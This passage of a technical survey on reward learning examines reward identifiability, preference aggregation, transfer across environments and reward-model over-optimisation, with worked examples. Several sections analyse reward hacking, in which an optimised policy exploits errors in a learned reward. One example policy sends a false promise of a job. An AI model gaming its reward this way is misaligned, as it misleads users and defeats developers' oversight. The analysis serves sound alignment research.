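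In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) take the data as given and calculate the smallest corrections to individual replies' scores that would make a weighted sum respect both unanimous and majority preferences. These corrections do not help with new replies, so they also developed a method that penalises the weighted sum itself each time it violates one of these preferences. On a dataset of real annotators, this method produced 16% fewer violations than a Bradley–Terry fit.

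### Cycles and richer features

Sometimes no reward can match every majority preference. Suppose one person ranks three replies X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with a reward model's features. They measure how much worse a reward predicts pooled choices than a perfect predictor would, and split this excess loss into two parts:

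excess loss = E[D(p ‖ p̃)] + E[D(p̃ ‖ q)]

Here p is the true share of people who prefer one reply to another, and q is the share the reward predicts. The middle quantity, p̃, is the average of p over all pairs of replies with the same features. The first term is the information the features lose. The second is the remaining conflict between people's choices and the single reward.

Suppose the features cannot distinguish X from Z in the cycle. Two thirds of people prefer X to Y and one third prefer Z to Y, which averages to one half, so the cycle is no longer visible. The loss is about 0.08 bits per comparison, all from the first term. If the features distinguish all three replies, the first term is zero, but the best reward still gives all three the same score, so the same loss now comes entirely from the second term.

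Adding features to a reward model never raises the lowest loss it can reach, because the new features can be left unused. The formula therefore does not imply Dong and colleagues' conclusion that richer features can make a reward model worse. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest for an intermediate number of features, but this pattern must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or restrictions on the rewards considered. Richer features do reveal disagreements that coarser ones hide, which helps in judging whether a single reward is appropriate.

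### Agreeing about many objectives

The number of values matters as well as the number of people. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes for N agents, some human and some AI, to agree about M objectives. These might be helpfulness, honesty, privacy and so on. Each objective f gives a number from 0 to 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents begin with different beliefs and private information about the actual state, and they exchange messages. They succeed if

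P(|E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

for every objective j and every two agents i and k, where E_i[f_j] is the value that agent i expects. In other words, any two agents must give nearly the same estimate of how well each objective is met.

Nayebi's lower bound states that, in the worst case, the agents must exchange on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε) bits

The proof appears in Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. Each agent holds a private number, and the objective depends on the sum of these numbers. An agent must send at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits about its own number for another agent to estimate the sum well enough, which is 5.6 bits for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Each objective uses separate numbers, so the required bits add up across objectives. The proof also adds them up over all pairs of agents, which gives the N² factor.

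This last step seems wrong, because the same message can serve many pairs. The agents could send their numbers, suitably rounded, to a coordinator who adds them and sends back the total. That takes 2(N − 1) messages of about log₂(N/ε) bits each, so the number of bits grows roughly as N log N. For 100 agents and ε = 0.01, this is less than 3,000 bits per objective, while summing over pairs gives about 27,600. The original argument does support a number of bits proportional to the number of objectives, if the objectives have nothing in common.

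Nayebi also gives algorithms that reach agreement. The agents first exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with a common starting point, and then continue from there until their estimates are close. This takes at most on the order of

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε²δ²) messages

where D is the largest number of possible states for any objective. The agents must be perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, report honestly, and know what kinds of information the others have. Even so, D can be enormous. A situation described by 50 yes-or-no facts has about 10¹⁵ possible states. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, the guaranteed time grows exponentially with D. These figures show what particular algorithms can achieve, and faster ones may exist.

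### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Reward hacking means getting a high learned reward in a way that people do not want. Nayebi concludes that it is "globally inevitable" when there are many possible states and only finitely many samples. In the theorem behind this, two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν, for example about one very rare state. A protocol that relies on random sampling can need on the order of 1/ν samples before the agents exchange their first message. If ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, the number of samples grows exponentially.

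Random samples often miss rare situations, so developers cannot rely on them to check every one. The learned reward may still be right in the situations they miss, since it may generalise correctly from others, and the system may not find and exploit every error. The theorem shows that random sampling cannot rule out reward hacking, but not that hacking must occur. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate oversight on the situations where errors would be most dangerous, is sensible whether or not hacking is inevitable.

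### Can all human values be encoded?

The theorem alone does not establish Nayebi's broadest conclusion, that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" and people will therefore have to prioritise. Its lower bound on communication is proportional to M, the number of objectives, so it becomes exponential only if M does. For two agents and a million unrelated objectives, the bound is about 5.6 million bits, or 700 kilobytes. No single person could answer enough questions to provide that much information, but a large population or a computer easily could.

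It is also unclear what counts as one objective. Honesty could be one objective or several, such as honesty towards children, in court and at a surprise party. Combining them reduces M but increases D, because the combined objective has to cover more kinds of situation.

Most importantly, the proof gives every objective its own private numbers, so agreement about one objective gives no information about the others. Suppose instead that a million objectives are all weighted averages of the same ten concerns, with known weights. If the agents agree about those ten to within ε, they also agree about the million to within ε. The theorem therefore limits agreement about values that share no structure. How much structure human values share is an empirical question. Nayebi also recommends looking for small sets of objectives that people can agree on.

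The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* goes further and argues that human values are learnable only because evolution forced motivation through a few narrow channels. It relies on a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from an expert's demonstrations:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

where m is the number of demonstrations, k the number of features in the reward, and γ the discount factor. With the post's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the results are as follows.

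| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that learning complex values would take at least 20 billion demonstrations. Its arithmetic is correct, but the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, so fewer may be enough. The post also treats ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%. In the formula, ε is an absolute loss, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the total reward can be as high as 100, so the tolerance is 0.1% of that maximum. For a tolerance of 10%, the formula gives 2.1 million demonstrations for 1,000 features.

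Even the strong dependence on k comes from assuming that the combined weight of the features can grow with their number. If the weights can add up to at most 1, the same proof requires 12 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 million for 1,000 (with the post's ε and a discount factor of 0.99). A hundred times as many features then requires less than twice as much data.

The post is right that dimension can matter. Under Zhu and colleagues' minimax bound for comparisons, a hundred times as many features requires a hundred times as many answers if coverage stays the same. But having few dimensions does not make values simple. In the discussion below the post, a reader conceded that a language model may represent goodness as a single direction in its internal activity. That direction has meaning only because of everything else the network has learned. Learning from few answers therefore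 depends on the model having already learned suitable concepts.

### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, claim that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at once. They define the three properties as follows:

- A policy is ε-representative if the estimate of its value, averaged over the whole population, is within ε of the true average.
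- A procedure is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the dimension of the problem and the amount of data, and with 1/ε and log(1/δ).
- A policy is δ-robust if, under a randomly drawn disturbance such as an attack or a change in circumstances, its average value stays above a chosen minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their central formula says that representativeness and robustness together require at least on the order of

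κ · 2^d / (ε² · n · δ) operations

where d is the number of dimensions of context and κ is a further factor. The paper is a position paper and does not derive this bound. If n is the size of the population, as it is elsewhere in the paper, the formula also implies that larger populations are easier to serve, which contradicts the argument.

The definitions do not imply an impossibility either. Representativeness is defined by how accurate an estimate is, so a policy that everyone hates is representative if the developers know that everyone hates it. If people rate a policy from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 18,400 people gives the average rating to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. Sahoo and colleagues say 10 to 100 million samples are needed. Robustness depends on the chosen minimum, and a cautious policy might meet a modest one with few resources.

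The claim that a learner must examine exponentially many cases again depends on assuming that values share no structure. If each combination of context features had its own unrelated value, 50 yes-or-no features would require examining about 10¹⁵ cases. Sahoo and colleagues describe real tensions but have not shown that they are unavoidable. For example, developers who choose annotators with similar backgrounds get more consistent data that represents fewer people.

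### Disagreements that more information would not settle

In Nayebi's model, the agents share every objective and disagree only about how well each is met. Enough communication can resolve such disagreements, but not disputes between people who know they want different things.

Suppose developers knew exactly how much each of the 100 people gains or loses from A. To conclude that A is worse by 340, they would still need a common scale for everyone's gains and losses, which comparisons do not provide. If one person answers twice as consistently as another, a Bradley–Terry fit treats that person's preferences as twice as strong, although the person may simply be more careful. Aiyer and Shao avoid this problem by assuming that everyone is equally consistent.

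Even with a common scale, developers would still need a rule for combining people's rewards. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with a reply worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Adding people's rewards gives the two replies the same total, but multiplying them favors the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Developers cannot learn whether to add or multiply from further facts about the two replies. They could ask people which rule they prefer, but people may disagree about that as well, and combining their answers requires another rule.

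One way to handle the cycle of X, Y and Z is to choose at random, sending each reply a third of the time. A method called Nash learning from human feedback does this by looking for a policy that wins at least half of all pooled comparisons against any other policy. Halpern and colleagues report that it also achieves the best possible guarantee on average reward when each person gives one anonymous answer. That guarantee doesn't show whether a lottery is a fair way to settle a moral disagreement.

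Developers can also train several reward models and give different people different policies. That works well for disagreements about tone or length, where one user's choice does not affect anyone else. It does not work for disagreements about whether an assistant should help with something that affects others, such as writing a misleading political advertisement.

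## Does a good decision require the true reward?

Gaps in what feedback can reveal matter only if they affect what a system does. Suppose an office assistant orders lunch for a woman who has always picked the vegetarian dish over the meat dish. She might object to killing animals, dislike the taste of meat, or think that vegetables are healthier. Seeing her make the same choice again would not show which. But the assistant should order the vegetarian dish whatever her reason, so it does not need to know.

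Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. Let f(R) again be the feedback from people with reward function R, and let g(R) be whatever the system has to work out from the reward, such as the best policy. The feedback is sufficient if, for any two reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For the data to be enough, every reward function consistent with them must lead to the same choice. Whether this holds depends on what the learned reward is used for as well as on the data. If the canteen starts serving fish, the woman's possible reasons no longer all lead to the same choice, so the same thousand lunches are no longer enough.

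### Most feedback is enough if nothing changes

The argument that a good decision doesn't require the true reward is strongest when the system acts in the environment where it learned and people give feedback in the way the learner assumes. Under these conditions, the results of Skalse and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate imply the following.

| Unlimited feedback of this kind | Determines the best policy | Determines the ranking of all policies |
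|---|---|---|
| Exact totals for whole paths | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths or fragments | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational person | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a perfect demonstrator | Yes | Usually not |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Not always | Not always |

Noisy demonstrations are consistent with many rewards, but those rewards all rank policies in the same order. Noiseless comparisons are the exception because they give only the order of outcomes, which does not determine whether a gamble is worth taking.

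The last column matters because training does not always find the best policy. As the job applicant's three replies showed, a reward can rank the right reply first and still rank imperfect policies in the wrong order. Developers who relied on such a reward might keep the worse of two policies.

Some mistakes about what a perfect demonstrator values are harmless. If someone always takes one of two equally good routes to work, a learner may conclude that the other route is worse. It will then always take the demonstrator's route, which is just as good.

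### When the odds change

Suppose that applying for a job leads to an interview half the time. One person does not care about the result, so an interview and a rejection are both worth 0. Another values an interview at +10 and a rejection at −10. Applying is worth 0 on average to both of them, so their decisions about whether to apply look the same. Then a better letter raises the chance of an interview to 90%. Applying is still worth 0 to the first person, but to the second it is now worth

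0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

The same example works for any number L, not just 8. Rewards of 1.25 × L for an interview and −1.25 × L for a rejection average 0 at even odds and L when the chance of an interview is 90%. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any choice of values for the actions whose odds have changed, some reward function fits the original feedback and gives those actions exactly those average rewards in the new environment. The theorem covers all feedback that stays the same when reward is redistributed over successor states, including perfect and noisy demonstrations. If the odds change for every action, such feedback guarantees nothing about the new environment.

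Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions can fit the same demonstrations and still disagree almost completely in a new environment, even if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change only slightly. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. In the new environment, this distance can be arbitrarily close to 1.

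This is a worst case, and it can require very extreme rewards. If the chance of an interview rises only from 50% to 51%, applying can be worth 8 only if an interview is worth +400 and a rejection −400. Now suppose both rewards lie between −10 and 10, and not applying is worth 0.5. Not applying is the best choice at even odds, and remains so under every reward that fits until the chance of an interview exceeds 52.5%. Limiting the size of the rewards therefore makes small changes in the odds safe, but it would not help if the chance of an interview rose to 90%.

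A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, the steps from A to B and from B to the end earned 0 and 1. Potential shaping with a potential of 100 at B changes these rewards to 90 and −99. With a discount factor of 0.9, both versions give a return of 0.9. If the discount factor rises to 0.91, the original return is 0.91 and the shaped one is 90 − 0.91 × 99 = −0.09, so a system maximizing the shaped reward would stay at A and earn nothing. This could happen whenever a system discounts future rewards more or less than the people it learned from.

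The theorem about odds relies on rewards that depend on the successor state. Assuming that rewards depend only on the current state and the action rules out redistribution on its own. But this assumption has to be true of the person, and it removes less ambiguity than one might expect. For example, we can treat the interview and the rejection as separate states and attach +10 and −10 to whatever the applicant does there. Applying is again worth nothing on average at even odds and a great deal at 90%. Skalse and Abate note that such changes, which combine shaping with redistribution, remain possible under this assumption.

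Asking about outcomes is a better remedy. If the two applicants compare a path that ends in an interview with one that ends in a rejection, the first picks at random and the second picks the interview almost every time. With Bradley–Terry noise, comparisons of whole paths determine the ranking of policies for any new odds, as long as the discount factor stays the same and no new steps become reachable. This assumes people judge results. If they instead judge how good the decisions were, as Knox and colleagues propose, redistribution cannot be detected from their comparisons either.

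Another remedy is to watch people in more than one environment, which can identify the reward up to a constant if the data are perfect. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this method can be fragile. In its example, actions have no effect on what happens next in one environment and almost none in the other. A wrong reward can then explain the expert behavior in both environments almost perfectly and still lead to poor decisions in a third, where actions do affect what happens next.

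### Finding the best reply is easier than matching a policy

Limited feedback is also more useful if the system only has to choose well. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for praise and 2 for the warning, but the learned rewards are 1 and 9. If the starting model sends each reply equally often and the penalty weight β is 1, the ideal RLHF policy sends the warning 73% of the time, while the policy trained on the learned rewards sends it more than 99.9% of the time. These probabilities are wrong, but a system that only has to pick the better reply would still correctly pick the warning.

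*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* compares how fast a learner can identify the favourite reply with how fast it can match the ideal probabilities. With a fixed dataset, the logarithmic rate described earlier holds for the favourite reply, while the known guarantee for the probabilities is the slower 1/ε. With fresh comparisons in each round, the total regret from sending the favourite stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are, while the known bound for matching the probabilities grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

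The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of rewards the learner considers. It also assumes that under every reward in the class, each prompt has a single best reply that beats the runner-up by at least some fixed margin. This second assumption seldom holds for language, because a good reply usually has paraphrases that are just as good. Choosing between paraphrases does no harm, but the proof does not cover such ties.

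The guaranteed rate can also be very slow. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and any reward with the wrong favourites has an average log-loss at least 0.01 higher than the true reward's when predicting people's choices. The paper's formula then gives a bound that halves only once every 6.4 million comparisons.

Learning was much faster in the paper's simulation, which had six actions, 25 unknown weights and a best action that always beat every other by at least 0.27. With fresh comparisons, regret was close to zero well before round 100. The simulation's class of reward functions included one that gives every action zero, so that no action is best. Fast learning may therefore not require the full margin condition.

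If the true reward lies outside the class, the regret may not fall to zero. Suppose three replies have lengths 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards 0, 2 and 1, and the learner considers only rewards proportional to length. If people compare all pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives about 0.43 per unit of length. The learner therefore always sends the longest reply, and its regret stays at 1 however many comparisons it is trained on.

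### Doing well on new prompts

Developers can train on only some of the prompts that users will send, so a policy also has to work well on new ones. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study this in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They ask how much the trained policy would change if developers replaced one training prompt with another, rather than how accurately the learner estimates the weights. Training is algorithmically stable if the policy would do about equally well on every prompt after any such swap. The policy then cannot depend much on the quirks of individual training prompts, so its average score in training is a good guide to its score on new prompts.

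A policy can do well even if the weights remain partly unknown. If every training prompt is in English, training provides no information about the value of correct French accents, but this does no harm if all later prompts are in English too. Li and colleagues express this as a feature coverage condition. They split the features of each possible reply into a part that training explored and a remainder, which must be no larger than about 1/n, where n is the number of training prompts. The policy's shortfall on new prompts then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of training prompts roughly halves the shortfall.

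That rate applies to a fully optimised policy. After T steps of gradient ascent, the bound gains a term of order T^(−1/4), or T^(−1/8) if each step uses one random prompt. With 10,000 prompts, these terms shrink to 1/√n only after 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps respectively. Actual training may need far fewer steps, since these are upper bounds.

Feature coverage is demanding because it must hold for every possible prompt and reply, so a single request for a letter in French could violate it. The constant in Li and colleagues' bound also depends on how much the features vary in the least-explored direction, although they describe the bound as free of the number of dimensions. Features of limited size have limited total variation, and the least-explored of r directions has at most 1/r of it. The bound is therefore at least of order √(r/n), much like the √(d/n) that Zhu and colleagues found for comparisons.

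More importantly, the analysis assumes that the learner knows the true rewards of replies to the training prompts. It explains how a policy can generalise without a consistent estimate of the reward's weights, but not how anyone could obtain those rewards from human comparisons. If developers use a fitted reward model instead, the theorem guarantees at most that the policy will score well on new prompts according to that model, including its mistakes. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, even that guarantee may not apply to what people want. Li and colleagues warn that ignoring misspecification in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

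### Which rewards can a system learn to act on?

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which classes of reward allow a learner to pick good replies. In their setting, each reply is either good or bad. A starting model writes k replies to each prompt, and each reply is good with probability at least q. The learner sees labels for all the replies to m training prompts. It must then pick a good reply from the k replies to a new prompt, with an error probability of at most ε.

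The answer depends on a number called the alignment dimension. If each of d cases consists of a prompt and two replies, there are 2^d ways to pick one winner per case. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which there is a set of d cases such that, for every way of picking the winners, some reward in the class makes every winner good and every loser bad.

Suppose there are only two prompts, a letter and a poem, and two possible replies to each, praise and criticism.

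| Class of rewards | Possible winners (letter, poem) | Alignment dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One reply is good and the other bad, the same for both prompts | Praise and praise; criticism and criticism | 1 |
| One reply is good and the other bad, separately for each prompt | All four combinations | 2 |
| Praise is always good, and criticism may be good too | Only praise can win | 0 |

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a system can learn to pick good replies from a finite number of labels if and only if the alignment dimension is finite. If there are infinitely many prompts and people's taste on each can vary independently of the others, the dimension is infinite, and labels for old prompts give no information about new ones.

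In the last row, the system can choose well without any labels and without knowing the reward. The dimension stays at 0 even with infinitely many prompts. No number of labels would show whether criticism is good on a new prompt, but the system can send praise whenever praise is among the candidates. If all the candidates are criticism, then criticism is almost certainly good, because with enough candidates at least one of them is nearly always good.

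For other classes, the learner in the proof first learns to identify the good reply in a pair with one good and one bad reply. On a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and picks the one with the most wins. This works if every comparison between a good and a bad reply is correct. With b bad candidates, each good one then wins at least b times, while a bad one can win at most b − 1 times, against the other bad ones.

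If each reply is good with a probability of at least 20% and the target error is 5%, the formula gives 19 candidates, or 171 pairs. The proof also shows that on the order of k²d/ε training prompts are enough. With k = 19 candidates, a dimension d of 100 and a target error ε of 5%, this is about 720,000 prompts with 19 labelled replies each, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper's lower bound is too weak to rule out any number of prompts in this case. The alignment dimension therefore determines whether learning is possible, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open how much data it takes. They also leave open the case where people compare replies with graded rewards, which is closer to ordinary RLHF.

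Their theorem also assumes that the true reward belongs to the class. If people want criticism of letters and praise for poems, no reward in the first row of the table fits, and a system that learns one taste for both will fail on one of them. Developers can allow a separate taste for each kind of request, but with 50 kinds the dimension rises to 50. Allowing a separate taste for every prompt would guarantee that the class includes the true reward, but would make learning impossible.

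The same tension affects transfer to new environments. Skalse and Abate prove that a new discount factor can reverse the ranking, but they point out that the proof doesn't apply if only one step in a task can carry reward, because then no two candidate rewards differ by potential shaping. This restriction is useful only if the person cares about just one step.

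## What happens when a system optimises a reward the data left open?

When several rewards fit the feedback but favour different behaviour, training a reward model settles on one of them, and the policy then learns to score well on it. Developers usually test the reward model on ordinary replies, like those that people compared. But optimisation pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring replies, some of which are unlike any that people judged. The scores of those unusual replies depend on how the reward model happens to extrapolate.

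### A small error in a rare place

Suppose the starting model gives the job applicant plain praise in half its replies and adds the warning in almost all the others. In one reply out of 10,000, it promises that the applicant is certain to get the job. The true rewards are 1 for plain praise, 2 for praise with the warning and 0 for the promise. The reward model scores the first two correctly, but none of the replies people compared contained the promise, and the reward model gives it 10.

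On the starting model's replies, the average error is 0.001 and the average squared error is 0.01. If developers test the reward model on 1,000 new pairs, there is an 82% chance that no promise appears and the reward model looks perfect.

Now the developers use best-of-n sampling, which means generating n replies and sending the one with the highest learned reward.

| Candidates | Chance of sending the promise | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
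|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.76 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.06 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Ten candidates give almost the best possible result, but 10,000 give a worse result than using no reward model. Developers who watch only the learned reward would see it rise at every step.

The same thing happens in RLHF. With a penalty weight β of 2, the ideal policy under this learned reward earns an average true reward of 1.61. With β at 1, it sends the promise 30% of the time and its average true reward is 1.21, which is lower than the starting model's.

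An error of size e that affects a share s of replies adds s · e² to the average squared error. If that average is ε², the error on those replies can be as large as ε/√s. For the same average, the error can therefore be ten times as large on replies that are a hundred times rarer.

A limit on the reward model's error that held for every possible reply would solve the problem. If no score is off by more than ε, the highest-scoring reply is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the model can overrate the former by ε and underrate the latter by ε. But testing a sample of replies cannot establish such a limit.

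### How much regret a small error allows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method of choosing replies can avoid this gap between error and regret. They consider a method that can sample from the starting model π₀ and look up learned rewards, but cannot see the true reward. For any such method, there are a true reward and a reward model with average squared error at most ε² for which

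regret ≥ ¼ · ε · √C

Regret is measured against a policy π* whose coverage coefficient is at most C. The coefficient here is the average, not the maximum, of π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over replies drawn from π*. The theorem requires C to be at least 16 and no larger than the starting model allows. When C is 100, a typical error of 0.1 can lead to regret of at least 0.25.

This is a worst case, and a low average error is still useful. Huang and colleagues also give a cautious method that matches the bound up to a constant, so a small enough error guarantees low regret compared with policies that stay close to the starting model. The further developers want to move from that model, the smaller the error must be. For example, a long reply that the starting model would write once in a trillion attempts has a coefficient of a trillion.

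Best-of-n sampling can do much worse than the bound. In bad cases its regret grows roughly as ε · √n, because larger samples include rarer replies with larger hidden errors. For any number of candidates, there is also a case where the regret is on the order of ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001 that is about 0.01, ten times ε. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with the number of candidates and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

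### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this rise and fall. Human judgements were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the true reward.

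Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The true reward, counted from the starting model's average, followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is not the penalty weight. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

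Random error alone would not produce such a fall. If the learned reward were the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of learned reward would bring half a point of true reward, so the true reward would never fall. The fall must therefore come from another kind of error, such as one that grows as replies become less typical.

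Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward, and found that it also fit well.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a simple law for how much. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with spread σ. A policy with KL divergence at most K from the starting model, based on M comparisons, can then improve on the average reply by at most

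σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given reply is relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the policy has no information about any others. It can do no better than pick the best relevant reply among those 2M, and the expected maximum of normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

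If every reply is relevant, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%. Extra data helps much less here than in the minimax bounds for a fixed set of replies, because the possible replies are almost unlimited and nearly always include a better one that nobody has compared. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Optimising beyond that point brings no benefit in their model, and it can do harm when the reward model is imperfect.

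In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model without noise, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward reached, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better than its square root did. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the reward grows very slowly with M, but not that it follows the square root of log M. Aouad and colleagues also chose the best number of candidates using the true reward, which developers cannot do.

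### When a penalty is not enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the usual KL penalty prevents over-optimisation depends on how common very large errors are. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a reply from the starting model has a 1/t² chance of a learned reward above t. The model then scores above a million once in a trillion replies. A policy that does so once in 100,000 replies raises the average learned reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of less than 0.0002. Its other replies are the same as before, so the user gains practically nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, such policies can reach any average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

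When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the result is the opposite, and relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit if that reward has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. It fails in the job applicant's case because the largest error is on the worst reply.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed. A search found strange strings of text with high scores, but the starting model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the best of these strings in 1% of replies would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average learned reward by only 0.02, so a KL penalty would easily prevent it.

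Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a learned reward must contain to be safe without any such restraint. Their agent knows its environment and perfectly maximises a learned reward r̂ over outcomes. To keep the average true reward r above a safety threshold v, the learned reward must satisfy

I(r; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(v ‖ b)

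Here p is the chance that the agent could bring about the outcome most likely to be attainable. D(v ‖ b) is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. The number b is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the learned reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true one. The factor 1/p appears because most outcomes are unattainable, so the reward has to identify a long list of safe alternatives.

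Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement would be astronomically larger, because identifying even one safe outcome may take terabytes. But the theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. They extend it to groups of outcomes that share a reward, with the groups still independent of each other. The theorem doesn't cover gradual similarity between outcomes, which reward models rely on. They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of information can help a system do better than it would uninformed, if it optimises weakly enough.

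### Equally accurate reward models that disagree

If the data leave part of the reward open, reward models trained on the same data should agree on familiar replies and disagree on unfamiliar ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial values and the sample of text it learns from. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

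The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy for summaries of Reddit posts, 69.2% for helpful dialogue and 91.3% for the factual consistency of news summaries. The standard deviation did not exceed 1.2 percentage points for any task or model size.

But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 candidates for the first two tasks, their choices differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more. Training a policy against one of the reward models increased the disagreement, since the policy moved towards replies that this model happened to score highly.

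An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, should help if their errors differ. On Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge, best-of-n sampling produced better summaries than the starting model at these rates:

| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

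The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the dialogue data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and included longer passages copied from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, leaving fewer details that could be wrong. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that their scores are right for unfamiliar replies.

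More recent work finds that the choice of base model affects the values a reward model learns. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama-based models to words about individual achievement and freedom.

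Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the difference between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 comparisons, which were not enough to close the gap between either of them and a third base, Qwen. Another developer's models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserves more of the base model. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the pattern is what one would expect if pretraining fills in what the comparisons leave open. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect in full replies, where reward models slightly favour text from their own base model even after allowing for differences in training data.

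### Learning the wrong cause

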